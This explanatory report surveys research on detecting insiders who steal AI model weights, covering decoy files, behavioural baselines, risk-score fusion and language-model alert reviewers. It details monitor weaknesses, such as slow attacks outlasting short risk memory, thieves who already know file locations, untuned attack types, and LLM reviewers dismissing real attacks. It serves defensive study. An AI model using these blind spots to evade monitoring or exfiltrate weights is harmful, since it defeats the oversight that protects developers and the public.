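Ben Salem and Stolfo, at Columbia University, studied thieves who use another person's account. In *Monitoring Technologies for Mitigating Insider Threats* (2009), Bowen, Ben Salem and colleagues call these thieves masqueraders, and call those who use their own legitimate access traitors. A researcher who steals a model she works on is a traitor. A masquerader, such as an outsider who has stolen her password, is much easier to catch because he doesn't know his way around the system.

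In *Modeling User Search Behavior for Masquerade Detection* (2011), Ben Salem and Stolfo gave 60 computer science students 15 minutes each at a colleague's unattended desktop. The machine held more than 100,000 files, at least 80 of them with personal information. One group played a worker with money problems and a grudge, looking for anything of financial value. A second group played a worker who had lost their own hard drive and needed to finish an urgent project. A third group had no particular reason to use the computer and could do as they liked.

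The would-be thieves opened far more files than legitimate users and spent more of their time browsing through folders. They didn't use the desktop search tool more, although the researchers had expected them to. Most participants avoided the tool because they knew they would be penalized if discovered. A detector that relied on search queries would have missed the behaviour it was built to detect, but counting opened files still worked.

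For the detector, the researchers recorded 18 other students on their own computers for an average of four days. They trained a model of each owner's normal behaviour on the first 80% of the records, using three measures from each two-minute period: the number of files opened, the number of automated searches and the share of actions spent browsing folders. The models flagged every two-minute period of malicious activity and 1.1% of the periods when the owner was at work. Earlier detectors, tested on an older collection of typed commands, had caught 27% to 76% of impostors, with false-positive rates of 1.3% to 7.7%.

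A recall of 100% and a false-positive rate of 1.1% give a likelihood ratio of about 91, almost the same as the example detector in the previous section. But these rates apply to two-minute periods, a much smaller unit. Eight hours of continuous work contain 240 such periods, so an honest person would set off two or three false alarms a day, and 1,000 researchers would set off about 2,600. The 1.1% is also an average, and the rate varied widely between people. It was between 11% and 15% for two students with little recorded data.

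A more basic weakness of the comparison is that the false alarms came from owners using their own computers in ordinary life, while the detections came from strangers with 15 minutes at a laboratory machine. The models may have partly picked up the unfamiliar machine and the time limit. The students with the broken hard drive could have been used to test this, since they were innocent strangers at the same desktop, but the reported false-positive rate doesn't include them. Later results were less impressive. Slides from Allure Security Technology, which licensed Columbia's patents, describe a week-long study of 160 legitimate users and report 68% detection at a 1% false-positive rate, even with decoy files added to the behavioural models.

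Decoys are planted files that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. In *Decoy Document Deployment for Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (2011), the Columbia researchers tested them in two studies. Their paper *On the Design and Execution of Cyber-Security User Studies* reports that 40 students playing thieves searched a computer that contained decoys. All of them opened at least one within ten minutes, 17 of them in the first minute. This time the test also included innocent strangers, the students in the broken-hard-drive and no-reason groups. They opened very few decoys, so whether people opened the files did depend on what they were looking for.

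Owners sometimes opened decoys by accident. In the other study, 52 students each planted between 10 and 40 decoys on their own computers and opened them 41 times in total in about a week. More than half of those accidents happened to the 13 students who had planted 40. Media players probably caused some of them, because they scan whole folders for new music. An evaluation job that reads every checkpoint in a directory would also open any decoy model files there, a control discussed in a later section.

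Both methods depend on the thief being unfamiliar with the system. Ben Salem and Stolfo couldn't have one student play all three roles, normally the best way to cancel out differences between people, because the student would have known the files by the second round. A researcher working on a training run knows its files from the start. She may also know which files are decoys, and Bowen and colleagues expect highly privileged insiders to be fully aware that a system contains decoys. The Columbia results therefore apply to theft through a stolen researcher account, but offer little help in detecting theft by the researcher herself.

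### Messages that provoke a reaction

All these detectors rely on a thief doing something unusual unprompted. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded a more active approach from March 2016 to December 2019. IARPA's *SCITE* (Scientific advances to Continuous Insider Threat Evaluation) describes how researchers looked for active indicators, which are messages or events that malicious and ordinary employees would react to differently. For example, a notice that certain file searches may attract attention should not affect someone searching for work reasons, but a spy might stop.

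*Eye Tracking the Insider Threat* (2019) reports eight studies by a University of Central Florida team that simulated jobs in a bank and an intelligence unit. Some participants did the job honestly, and others did matching work as undercover agents. The researchers told the agents that an eye tracker was monitoring them and that detection would bring severe penalties. In one scenario, the agents' hacking caused a visible spike on a network monitor, and their eyes then tended to rest longer on each point. A threshold of 230 milliseconds caught 46% of the agents and wrongly flagged 9% of the honest workers.

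That is a likelihood ratio of about 5. If one employee in 1,000 is a thief, a positive result raises that employee's chance of being one to about one in 200. The researchers had also expected the agents to show more stress, but stress was a weaker signal than attention. They suggest that a laboratory can't make people as anxious as a real crime would. Another possible reason is that the "insiders" were playing American agents spying on a Swiss bank or a Russian intelligence unit, which gave them little to feel guilty about.

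Active indicators sent by email are closer to what a company could use. In one test, Wasko, Rhodes and colleagues (2021) had people take turns as an honest employee and a malicious one in an office game. *Using alternate reality games to find a needle in a haystack* reports that the most effective messages offered a chance to gather desirable information, for instance by applying for an administrative post with more access. People were significantly more likely to respond to most of these messages when playing the malicious employee, and personality couldn't explain the difference because the same people played both roles. Messages meant to bring out fear of discovery or extra watchfulness worked less well.

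An AI company would have trouble finding a message that thieves respond to and honest researchers ignore. Advertising a post with more access would also attract ambitious staff, who often apply for such posts. If security announced an audit of weights-only copies, a thief might delete hers, but so would many honest researchers who had been meaning to clear their storage. IARPA lists the use of active indicators by a government body and a commercial organisation among the programme's main achievements, but its account gives no error rates from either.

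### People who choose to betray

A volunteer told to steal may do what he imagines a thief would do, such as copying everything in sight and acting furtively. If so, the experiment measures a popular idea of theft. Ben Salem and Stolfo defend role-play by citing Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people followed an authority's instructions even against their own values. Those experiments are a good reason to think volunteers will carry out the task, but they don't show that volunteers will do it the way a real thief would. Caputo and colleagues also found that it took considerable effort and repetition to make participants take in the role at all.

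*Detecting Betrayers in Online Environments Using Active Indicators* (Rizzo, Jemmali and colleagues, 2018) addressed part of this problem by letting participants choose whether to betray their team. In its online guessing game, also funded by IARPA, some players received a secret offer of $2 to pass information to the opposing team. After exclusions, the sample included 76 players who accepted, 74 who refused and 83 who never received the offer. The betrayers reported more guilt afterwards than either of the other groups, so the betrayal seems to have felt somewhat real to them, even for $2.

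After the offer, the betrayers sent an average of 23.5 chat messages, compared with 16.6 for those who refused and 12.8 for the controls. The researchers had expected guilty players to withdraw from their team, and they suspect that the betrayers were trying to look like good teammates. People told to act like traitors might well have gone quiet, which would make an experiment that relies on such instructions misleading on this point.

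Using message counts to detect betrayers caught 30% of them and wrongly flagged about 5% of controls, a ratio of 6.24. That ratio is probably too high, because the researchers tried many measures and adjusted each threshold on the same players to get a good ratio. Even at that strength, eight independent signals would be needed to reach the combined ratio of 500,000 required in the previous section's example. In this game, combining signals didn't multiply their ratios. A model that used all 15 groups of measures had a ratio of 2.93, although it may have been set to catch more betrayers.

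The sample still isn't much like a population of thieves. The experimenters had adjusted the payment in advance so that about as many players would accept as refuse. About half of those offered it accepted, so the betrayers were fairly typical people. If only one researcher in 1,000 would ever steal a model, that person may be unusual in ways no such game can reproduce, and would be weighing years in prison rather than two dollars. A real thief can also wait months for a convenient loss spike, while the longest of these tasks lasted a week.

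Small experiments also measure false-positive rates poorly. Suppose a third of the participants in MITRE's 2021 study were in the benign group, and a detector flagged none of those 50 people. The true false-positive rate could still be almost 6%. The earlier example required a rate of about 0.0016% per session. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector meets that rate would take roughly 190,000 legitimate sessions with no false alarms, and only a company's own records could supply that many.

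Role-play is better suited to ruling signals out than to confirming them. MITRE's participants had a week, a clear motive and orders not to get caught, and their working hours still weren't worth monitoring. There is little reason to include a signal that fails under those conditions in a detector until someone produces better evidence for it.

### Thieves who know where the file is

The most consistent finding is that thieves search differently from legitimate users. MITRE's malicious volunteers collected more widely, and Columbia's opened more files. Both groups had to search because they didn't know which documents existed or where they were, and they also had to decide which were worth taking.

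A researcher who works on a model already knows the path to its checkpoint because she uses it regularly. This makes it hard to follow MITRE's advice to concentrate on the period before the data leaves, since her activity in that period may consist of listing a directory once and loading the checkpoint once.

Some thefts of weights would still involve a search. A member of another team might have to find out where the newest model is stored. Someone who wants to run a stolen model, or train the next one, may also search for code, data recipes and notes from projects they never worked on. The experiments apply more directly to these ordinary documents than to the weights. However, an honest researcher who joins a project or takes over a colleague's failed run would leave similar session records, and none of the experiments included such a researcher.

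## Behavioural baselines tested in simulated environments

A company can also compare a researcher's current activity with her past activity, which requires no examples of theft. A behavioural baseline is a statistical description of what is normal for a person, role, job or dataset, and a detector raises an alert when new activity differs enough from it. Security researchers often test these detectors on simulated companies, where they know which events are attacks because they inserted them.

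### Computing a baseline

To build a baseline, a security team has to choose whose behaviour to describe, what to measure, how much history to use and how to score departures from it. Suppose the team measures how many gigabytes one researcher read from checkpoint storage on each of her last ten working days. The amounts, invented for easy arithmetic, are 16, 32, 64, 32, 8, 32, 128, 32, 32 and 32 GB.

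Amounts of data tend to vary by multiples, with many ordinary days and a few enormous ones, so the team takes logarithms first. In base 2, an increase of 1 means twice as much data. The ten days become 4, 5, 6, 5, 3, 5, 7, 5, 5 and 5, with a mean m of 5 (32 GB) and a standard deviation s of 1 (a factor of two). The z-score of a new day with x gigabytes is its distance from the mean in standard deviations:

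z = (log₂ x − m) / s

In his main configuration, Canale raises a signal when z reaches 4, which for this researcher means 512 GB in a day.

On the evening of the loss spike, the researcher reads two checkpoints, or 280 GB, and scores 3.1, which is too low for an alert. Without the logarithms, she would have scored 7.5, and an ordinary debugging task would have triggered an alert. Sessions A and B get the same score because she reads the same files in both. A thief with no loss spike to investigate would need to read only one checkpoint, or 140 GB, and would score 2.1, which is less unusual by this measure than a legitimate comparison of two checkpoints.

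An office worker who normally reads 0.1 GB a day, with the same spread, would score above 10 for reading the same 140 GB. For an interpretability researcher who reads 10 TB a day, it would add about 0.02 to the score. Volume baselines therefore work best against people with no reason to handle weights, but a careful company wouldn't let those people open the files.

A ten-day window gives ten days equal weight and ignores everything earlier. An exponentially weighted moving average lets old days fade gradually instead:

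μₜ = α xₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) μₜ₋₁

Here μₜ is the expected value for today, xₜ₋₁ is yesterday's value, and α sets how quickly the average changes. Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework*, use an α of 0.08 for activity counts in a simulated company. Each update moves the average 8% of the way towards the newest value, and an old value loses half its weight in about eight updates. They score a departure as

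|xₜ − μₜ| / (σₜ + ε)

where σₜ is the usual spread and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. They cap the score at 6 so that a single spike can't dominate. The cap makes sense for noisy measures such as logins, but one large copy may be all there is to see of a weight theft.

### Novelty, peers and the order of events

Some baselines record only whether something has happened before. A novelty detector keeps a list of pairs, such as a person and a dataset, and raises a signal when a new pair appears. Canale's baselines cover 16 kinds of behaviour, including a new dataset for a person, a new reader for a dataset, and activity at an hour when the person has almost never worked.

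For checkpoints, the result depends on what counts as a dataset. Nearly every load is new if each saved file is a separate dataset, but if the whole run is one dataset, a researcher on the project produces only one signal, on her first day.

A peer-group baseline compares people with others in the same role or team. In the fuller versions of their system, Kausar and colleagues treat a person's exports as suspicious only if they far exceed those of people in similar roles. This helps when a whole team reads more data before a deadline, and it provides a comparison for a new hire. It helps much less with someone who has a unique job, such as the only engineer who converts checkpoints. Canale did not implement peer groups, so his results don't show how much they would help.

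Isolation Forest is an algorithm that detects unusual observations using many measures at once. It splits the data at random values of randomly chosen measures until each observation is isolated, which takes fewer splits for unusual observations. Canale applied it to hourly summaries of each person, device and service, with measures such as the number of events, the bytes moved and the share of activity outside 07:00 to 20:00. It flags an hour that scores above 99.5% of the training hours for that type of entity, so by design it flags about one ordinary hour in 200.

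A sequence model uses the order of events. Canale's version raises a signal when an event isn't among the ten most common successors of the two events before it, provided that pair has occurred at least 20 times. The model doesn't use the time of day, so the same commands score the same at noon and at 3 a.m. In a research group, listing checkpoints, loading two of them, dumping tensors and saving a copy would probably count as an ordinary sequence.

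### A company with a checkpoint thief

Canale's simulated company has 200 employees: 84 software engineers, 54 business staff, 30 site reliability engineers (who keep services running), 20 researchers and 12 security engineers. They use 343 devices, and 23 services run on 166 machines. The 35 log sources produce about 415,000 events a day, with identifiers that link each laptop to its owner and each owner to their jobs. The simulation labels both the 26 types of attack and the legitimate activity that resembles them, so a false alarm can be traced to the kind of work that caused it.

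Each run in the main experiments covers 36 hours. Detectors learn what is normal from the first 12 hours and are scored on the other 24, with results averaged over ten runs. To check for accidental giveaways, Canale tried to separate attack events from normal ones using only their identifiers, and did no better than chance. Using the events' contents worked to some extent, as it should.

The most relevant attack is the personal evaluation job that loads the production checkpoint. The accelerator log records the load, and the storage log records the file operations. A baseline can respond to a new reader of the dataset or to an unusual volume of reads. Canale reports that baselines detected between 77% and 100% of cases for this attack and one other, in which a service reads 10 to 30 times its usual volume. He doesn't specify in his summary which attack had which rate.

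The only separate figure for checkpoint loading is 33%. It comes from a method that combines signals and gives less weight to common ones, and Canale attributes the low result to this weighting. Checkpoint-loading signals must therefore have been fairly common in the simulation. The figure is also rough, because each attack type had only about 14 scored cases on average.

Even 100% recall on this attack would provide little evidence about session B. The simulated attacker uses a personal job to load a checkpoint that such jobs don't normally access, while the researcher in session B has been reading her own run's checkpoints for weeks.

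### Many detections, few within the alert budget

Canale ran the same detectors on his own simulation and on CERT r4.2, a synthetic dataset from Carnegie Mellon University that covers about 1,000 employees over 17 months and includes 70 malicious insiders. In the table, "within ten" means the share found by taking the highest-scored alerts first, up to his limit of ten false alerts a day.

| Technique | Simulated company: found | False alerts a day | Within ten | CERT: found | False alerts a day | Within ten |
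|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baselines | 56% | 317 | 7% | 89% | 291 | 53% |
| Isolation Forest | 36% | 270 | 3% | 17% | 23 | 13% |
| Sequence model | 58% | 14,000 | 4% | 100% | 12,399 | 1% |

In the simulated company, the baselines found more than half of the attacks but ranked few of them above honest work. Many alerts had equal scores, and even the 7% result depended on ordering these alerts by time. When Canale kept or dropped each group of tied alerts together, the baselines found nothing within the budget. A person's first use of a dataset is new whether she is stealing it or has just joined the project, so an analyst can't use novelty alone to decide which alert to open first.

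The sequence model did best on attacks involving people's accounts, finding 81% of them, while the baselines found 57%. But it raised 14,000 false alerts a day, or 70 per employee, which is more than any team could review.

Baselines found 53% of the insiders in CERT within the same budget of ten false alerts, compared with 7% in the simulated company. They may have done better because they had 30 days to learn instead of 12 hours, or because CERT's insiders are easier to notice. Either way, the 7% figure depends on the simulation as well as the method, and an AI company shouldn't expect to reproduce either number.

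Changing the evaluation can affect results as much as changing the simulation. Kausar and colleagues also tested Isolation Forest on CERT r4.2, a synthetic dataset that they describe as real. They found 90% of the malicious people with 15 false alerts a day, while Canale found 17% of the cases with 23. The two results aren't comparable, even though the algorithm and dataset have the same names, because Kausar and colleagues used daily records for 252 users, different measures and a score per person.

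The paper's own simulation has 42 people, of whom 8, almost one in five, are malicious. A system of rules, moving averages and fixed thresholds caught 95% of the malicious people, but only about 40% of the people it flagged were malicious. These figures imply that it also flagged roughly a third of the honest staff.

Elbasheer and Akinfaderin (2025), in *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection*, tried a more elaborate sequence model. They summarised each work session with 35 measures and arranged each user's sessions in order. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to reproduce the records of honest users. A poorly reproduced record differs from the training data, and a second algorithm determines whether the error is large enough to flag the user.

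In a test group of 30 honest and 70 malicious users, the system caught every malicious user with a precision of 99%. In another group, with 120 honest users and 5 malicious ones, it again caught every malicious user, but its precision was at best 42% because it wrongly flagged 7 of the honest users, or 5.8%. Among 1,000 researchers with one thief, that rate would produce about 58 false accusations and a precision below 2%. The system also judged people on up to 17 months of records, and a thief would have taken the model long before then.

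The order of sessions seemed to matter a lot in this experiment. A simpler network caught 96% of the malicious users in the first group with the ordered data, and 59% with an ordinary table. In MITRE's experiment with volunteers, by contrast, the order of events was almost no use, possibly because CERT's insiders act out scenarios that its designers wrote, and scripted behaviour may have a more regular order than that of real people.

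Newer simulations also suggest that CERT is too easy. *Chimera* (2025) uses language-model agents to play a company's staff, and four existing detectors did worse on its records than on earlier datasets. *HBEE* (2026), a study of simulated insiders, describes the drop from CERT as substantial. It also lists CERT's limits: the data are synthetic, predate tools such as Slack and GitHub, and include few malicious users.

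### Bulk transfers and nightly backups

Three of Canale's attack types move large amounts of data but leave evidence in only one log. In the first, a service reads whole database tables. In the second, a service scans an entire table of user data. In the third, copying between two sites rises to several times its usual level. No detector that stayed within the alert budget found any of these attacks, because none measured the relevant volumes.

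Canale then added baselines for the rows each account read from each table per hour and the bytes moved between sites every ten minutes. He scored the logarithm of each amount against earlier amounts, once using only those from the same hour of the day and once using those from any hour. The main legitimate activity that resembled theft was the nightly backup between 01:00 and 04:30, when backup traffic runs at about 30 times its daytime level.

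As part of the full detection system, the version that took the hour of day into account found 29 of the 39 attacks and added no false positives. The version that ignored the hour found 24 and produced ten false positives, all on backup traffic during the backup window. Backups also cause missed attacks. They raise traffic to 30 times the daytime level every night, and if the baseline includes them but ignores the hour, that volume counts as normal. A copy at five times the daytime level then looks small by comparison, even at noon.

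All of the improvement came from copying between sites, where detections rose from 2 of 14 attacks to 7 of 14. Both versions found 22 of the 25 database attacks. The likely reason is that when an account had fewer than five earlier values for an hour, the program used values from the account's other hours, then from its other tables, and then from other readers of the same table. A 36-hour run contains each hour of the day only once or twice, so the database baselines probably used these substitutes most of the time.

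Canale wrote the new baselines after seeing which attacks the old ones had missed. The result shows that a team can fix a gap in detection it knows about, but it is weaker evidence that baselines would catch attacks nobody has thought of. The database attacks also came from automated services, which behave more regularly than people do.

Training runs save and reload model weights day and night, so a run's schedule may be a more useful baseline than the time of day. A baseline could compare each transfer with the job expected to cause it, treating scheduled saves as normal and flagging copies with no matching job. This would remove many automatic transfers from the alerts, but it would still flag the copy a researcher makes by hand in session A. No published test appears to have tried this on checkpoints.

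### When honest work changes

A baseline relies on recent behaviour being a good guide to present behaviour. *METANOIA* (2025) presents an intrusion-detection system for cases where this fails because a user's legitimate behaviour has changed, for instance after a move to a new working environment. Such a change, usually called concept drift, can push false positives to an unacceptable level. The paper rejects forbidding people to change how they work as infeasible, and in research it would be absurd, because a new project means new datasets, collaborators and storage.

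Canale measured the combined effect of a service launch, a reorganisation in which people changed teams, and a holiday. False alerts from the baselines rose by about a quarter, from 317 to 393 a day. That seems manageable, but the runs lasted only a day and a half, so they can show only the immediate effect, and a research group may go through several such changes in three months.

*A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) simulated a single lasting change in honest behaviour, starting on day 5, 10 or 15, to represent a merger or a move to new systems. False positives increased the longer people worked in the new way, though the delay in detecting thefts did not grow indefinitely. A team that changes its storage system would therefore need to rebuild its baselines soon afterwards to keep false positives from increasing.

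A signal for new activity can also become useless when new activity is constant. In another experiment, Canale simulated attacks that used new malicious programs, then added 300 harmless new programs each working day. A method that gives less weight to frequent signals found 70% of these attacks before the harmless programs were added and only 5% afterwards. A signal for "first time anyone has read this checkpoint" would probably fail in the same way during training, since every new checkpoint has a first reader.

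New hires have too little history for a reliable baseline. Suppose the logarithms of a researcher's daily reads follow a bell curve, and the team knows its true mean and spread. A researcher doing legitimate work then reaches a z-score of 4 on about one day in 31,600, which for 1,000 researchers means about eight false alarms a year. With only ten days of history, the team can estimate the mean and spread only roughly, and the chance rises to about 1 in 360. If all 1,000 researchers had so little history, this measure alone would produce about 700 false alarms a year. Adding colleagues' history to the baseline, as Canale's volume baselines can, reduces false alarms if the new hire's work resembles theirs.

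The amount of activity also varies far more between people in a real organisation than in the simulation. The Gini coefficient measures this inequality from 0, where everyone does the same amount, to 1, where one person does everything. Activity in the simulated company has a Gini of 0.05, compared with 0.25 to 0.70 in the reference datasets that Canale examined. When he raised the simulation's Gini to 0.52, the share of attacks that Isolation Forest found fell from 34% to 16%, although the overall ranking of his detectors held. His Isolation Forest judges everyone by one shared standard, so a few very busy employees can make a wide range of behaviour look normal. An AI lab with one team writing petabytes of activations would be an extreme case.

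Gradual change causes the opposite problem, because a moving average follows it. Suppose an honest project grows so that a researcher's daily reading doubles every ten working days. With an α of 0.08 applied to the logarithms once a day, her average stays about 1.25 standard deviations behind her actual reading. After 100 working days she reads about 1,000 times as much as at the start, yet her score has never come near 4. The team may welcome the lack of alerts about a successful project, but dishonest reading that grew at the same rate would go unflagged too. Keeping an older, fixed baseline as a second check would reveal the growth, but it would also flag every project that succeeds. Continual updating also risks letting malicious activity into the training data and weakening later detection, as *METANOIA* acknowledges.

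A growing company has more of all these changes at once. When Canale multiplied the people and traffic by ten, the baselines' false alerts rose from 318 to about 2,700 a day, and the sequence model's rose from 14,000 to 100,000. The computation needed per event barely changed, so a larger company could easily run the detectors but would need far more analysts to read their alerts.

### Complete logs and 35 attacks a day

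Canale calls his positive results best cases because the simulated company records everything and labels it correctly. When he deleted 30% of the identifiers that connect events to people, devices and jobs, false alerts from the baselines rose from 318 to 512 a day. Research computing can easily lose such links, for example when a team shares an account or when an AI agent works under a researcher's name. A colleague's job on a shared account then looks like a sudden change in one person's habits.

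The simulated company also has about 35 attacks a day. Each day the baselines detect roughly 20 of them and raise 317 false alerts, so an analyst who reads every alert would regularly find a real attack. If the same 200 people committed one theft a year, the baselines would raise more than 100,000 false alerts over the year and have a 56% chance of catching the theft.

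## Combining weak signals and reviewing alerts with language models

Baselines produce so many false alerts partly because they react to each unusual event separately. Signal fusion keeps a running risk score for each person, device or service, and raises an alert only when the score is high enough. A language model can then read the events behind each alert and close alerts that look harmless. In simulations, both steps removed most false alerts, but they also discarded real attacks.

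### Adding up risk

In Canale's system, a risk score r runs from 0 to 1. When a signal with weight w arrives, the score becomes

r ← 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

This rule, called noisy-OR, moves the current score a fraction w of the way to 1. If each weight were the probability that its signal came from an attack, and the signals were independent, r would be the probability that at least one signal came from an attack.

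Common signals get less weight. In the version Canale recommends,

w = s / (1 + f/10)

where s is the score the detector gave the signal and f is the number of times a day its rule fires. A rule that fires 10 times a day keeps half its score, and one that fires 90 times a day keeps a tenth. Between signals, the risk halves every six hours. The system raises an alert when the risk reaches 0.7, as long as two different signals contributed or one of them had a weight of at least 0.5.

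Suppose a researcher sets off three signals in one day. The numbers are invented.

| Time | Signal | s | f | w | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | first read of another team's checkpoint | 0.8 | 10 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 16:00 | unusually large write to storage | 0.75 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 22:00 | transfer to a new destination | 0.9 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.72 |

By 16:00 the first signal's 0.4 has decayed to 0.2, and the second signal raises the score to 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Six hours later the score has halved to 0.3, and the third signal raises it to 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72, which triggers an alert that no single signal would have triggered alone.

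An engineer rescuing a colleague's failed run could also reach 0.72, because the formula treats signals with a shared cause as independent. Scores from this form of fusion are useful for ranking alerts, but a score of 0.72 doesn't mean a 72% chance of an attack. Canale checked this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and what happened, where lower is better. This form of fusion scored 0.24, only slightly better than the 0.25 from predicting 50% every time.

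A second version, graph fusion, also links entities that appear in the same events, such as a person, a job and the dataset it reads. Each signal passes 40% of its weight to its entity's neighbours, so a signal of weight 0.5 on a job counts as 0.2 against the person linked to it. Entities with more than 150 neighbours don't pass risk on, because a signal on a popular dataset would otherwise make everyone who uses it look suspicious. A checkpoint store shared by a large research team could easily exceed that limit.

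### Why the risk fades within hours

A slowly fading score accumulates harmless signals. When Canale lengthened the score's half-life from 1 hour to 24, false alerts rose from 9.7 to 120 a day. The share of attacks found within his limit of ten false alerts a day fell from 56% to 33%.

A short half-life works well for detecting an attack that produces a burst of signals, but it can miss one spread over weeks. If the three signals in the example came a day apart, the score would fall to a sixteenth of its value before each new signal, and the risk after the last one would be only 0.61. If they came a week apart, it would be 0.60, the weight of the last signal alone. A signal of weight 0.5 that arrived every day for a year would never raise the risk above 0.52.

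Canale's main tests couldn't reveal this drawback because they lasted only 36 hours or two days. In one of them, each attack consisted of three faint anomalies a few hours apart, and fusion caught 70% of them. He recommends a separate detector with a longer memory for slow attacks, but didn't build one. If a researcher copied and removed a checkpoint in one evening, both steps would at least fall within the six-hour memory.

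### How much fusion helped

The fairest comparison is with rules that a security team has adjusted to its own company. Canale tuned his rules by recording which ones fired on which people and services during ordinary work, then suppressing those combinations. He then used the tuned rules and the baselines as inputs to fusion.

| Method | Attacks found | False alerts a day | Found within ten |
|---|---|---|---|
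| Tuned rules alone | 60% | 62 | 52% |
| Fusion, weak discount for common signals | 62% | 290 | 10% |
| Fusion, strong discount | 62% | 30 | 49% |
| Tuned fusion, strong discount | 63% | 11 | 63% |
| Tuned graph fusion, strong discount | 71% | 19 | 71% |

Most of the improvement came from discounting common signals, which cut false alerts by about 90% without reducing the number of attacks detected. Tuning then improved the results further. The baselines alone had found 7% of the attacks within the same budget.

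These figures slightly overstate performance because Canale used the correct answers to set the thresholds at ten false alerts a day. When he chose thresholds on three simulated worlds and applied them to seven others, the two tuned versions of fusion still found 61% and 71%, while the tuned rules fell to 43%. But both versions of fusion exceeded ten false alerts a day in three or four of the seven worlds.

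The links between entities helped mainly with attacks that left evidence in several parts of the system. Tuned graph fusion found 81% of these within the budget, compared with 62% without the links. For attacks confined to one part, the links raised the share only from 63% to 66%.

Graph fusion found at least 93% of the attacks in which a personal job loads the production checkpoint, compared with 33% for fusion with the strong discount. A research group loads checkpoints far more often than this simulated company does, so the discount would probably be even larger there.

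### What context tables contribute

Combining signals about one person requires a record of which laptop, account and jobs are hers. Canale supplied this information in tables, then removed the tables one at a time. Without the table of device owners, false alerts from fusion rose from 31 to 51 a day, while the number of attacks it found stayed about the same. The system was treating a person and her laptop as two separate suspects, and both could trigger alerts.

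Removing the on-call schedule raised the tuned rules' false alerts from 67 to 76 a day, because the system no longer had a record of who had a reason to work at night. Removing the register of approved software builds had no measurable effect, since other logs contained the same evidence.

For checkpoints, the equivalent tables would list who belongs to each project, who owns each training run and which incidents are open. They could explain why an engineer suddenly starts reading another team's files. They would also clear session B, because its loss spike is real.

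### Results outside the main simulation

On the synthetic CERT r4.2 data, fusion with the weak discount found 46% of the insiders with 1.5 false alerts a day, while the baselines had found 89% with 291 false alerts a day. About one in nine alerts from fusion was real, compared with one in 200 from the baselines.

That saves a lot of work, but it doesn't show that fusion ranks insiders better, since the baselines found slightly more, 53%, within ten false alerts a day. The strong discount, which did so well in Canale's own simulation, found only 30% on CERT.

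Canale got a worse result on real data, which was 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory. The records include 169 cases of activity by a red team, people who attack a network to test it. Signals for a user's first login to a machine fired about 32,000 times a day, and at that rate the strong discount divides a signal's weight by about 3,200. Fusion raised three alerts a day and found none of the cases. After he added a neural network that predicts which connections are likely, one alert covered 19 of the cases. The records came from a single type of log, so there was little else to combine. An AI developer would have more kinds of logs, but a common signal such as a checkpoint load could lose its weight in the same way.

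### Attacks that nobody tuned for

Canale wrote 16 types of attack before he finalized the rules and 10 more afterwards. Tuned graph fusion found 97% of the attacks from the earlier types but only 30% from the later ones. Tuned rules found 85% and 22%, respectively. The checkpoint-loading attack is one of the later types.

This drop has two causes. Some rules catch the attacks they were written for and miss others. Fusion also had almost no signal for six of the ten later types. Three were the bulk transfers that no baseline measured at the time, and three were detected almost only by the sequence model, which wasn't part of fusion. Tuning therefore couldn't have brought recall close to 97%.

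A new method of theft may avoid both a company's rules and its measurements, so a detector's score on known attacks is a poor estimate of its chance of catching the next one. No AI developer has published a large collection of real weight thefts to tune detectors on, so almost any theft would be a new type.

### Language models as reviewers

Canale next gave each alert from fusion to a language model, along with up to 25 of the events behind it and the person's role, team and usual hours. The model labeled the alert "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" and gave a confidence level. A "benign" label with at least 70% confidence closed the alert. He tested Google's Gemini 4 and the cheaper Gemini 3.1 flash-lite.

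The models closed about 90% of the false alerts, which fell from 32.7 a day to about 3. But Gemini 4 also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that fusion had detected (31%), and flash-lite did so for 17 (44%). Every event the models cited was in the material they had received, so these attacks were missed because the models classified real evidence of an attack as harmless.

An alert on an attack was about six times more likely to remain after this review than a false alert. In the earlier example with 2.5 million sessions, the odds that an alert indicated theft were 1 to 5,600, and a similarly effective review would raise them to roughly 1 to 900. The review would be useful, but a person would still have to examine hundreds of innocent sessions for each theft.

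The model's instructions listed some suspicious-looking activities as common and legitimate, including emergency repairs, nightly backups and performance profiling. An AI developer would presumably add checkpoint debugging. The model would then close more alerts like session A, but the same instruction would also justify closing session B.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness when models had to search for evidence themselves. The researchers tested five ways of organising an investigation, all using OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, on 1,247 alerts from recorded network activity. Every approach dismissed at least 40.4% of attack alerts. In four of the five, the model dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing. Asking the model to review its own answer made the results worse. In one approach,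 the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones.

An empty search can be especially misleading while a theft is still in progress. At 22:31 in session B, a search for outgoing transfers would correctly find none, because the copy is still on team storage.

Tsegai and colleagues then split the work between separate agents. One gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, another challenges it, and a judge decides or asks for more evidence. Dismissing an alert requires positive evidence that the activity is harmless, or a sufficiently complete search. This system missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, including about 1.2% of the harmless ones.

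The test was fairly easy, though, because two detection rules accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and neither fired on any harmless activity in the sample. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of attacks with no false alarms, a better result than the new system's. The attacks were also mostly scans of web servers, so the study shows how a reviewer's investigation can go wrong, but not whether a reviewer could tell a researcher copying a checkpoint to debug it from one making the same copy to steal it.

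### Limiting what the model can close

A fixed policy can prevent some of a model's mistakes. Canale first required the model to be at least 90% confident before closing an alert, and barred it from closing any alert with a risk of 0.9 or more. This recovered 6 of the 17 attacks that flash-lite had lost, but added 4.6 false alerts a day.

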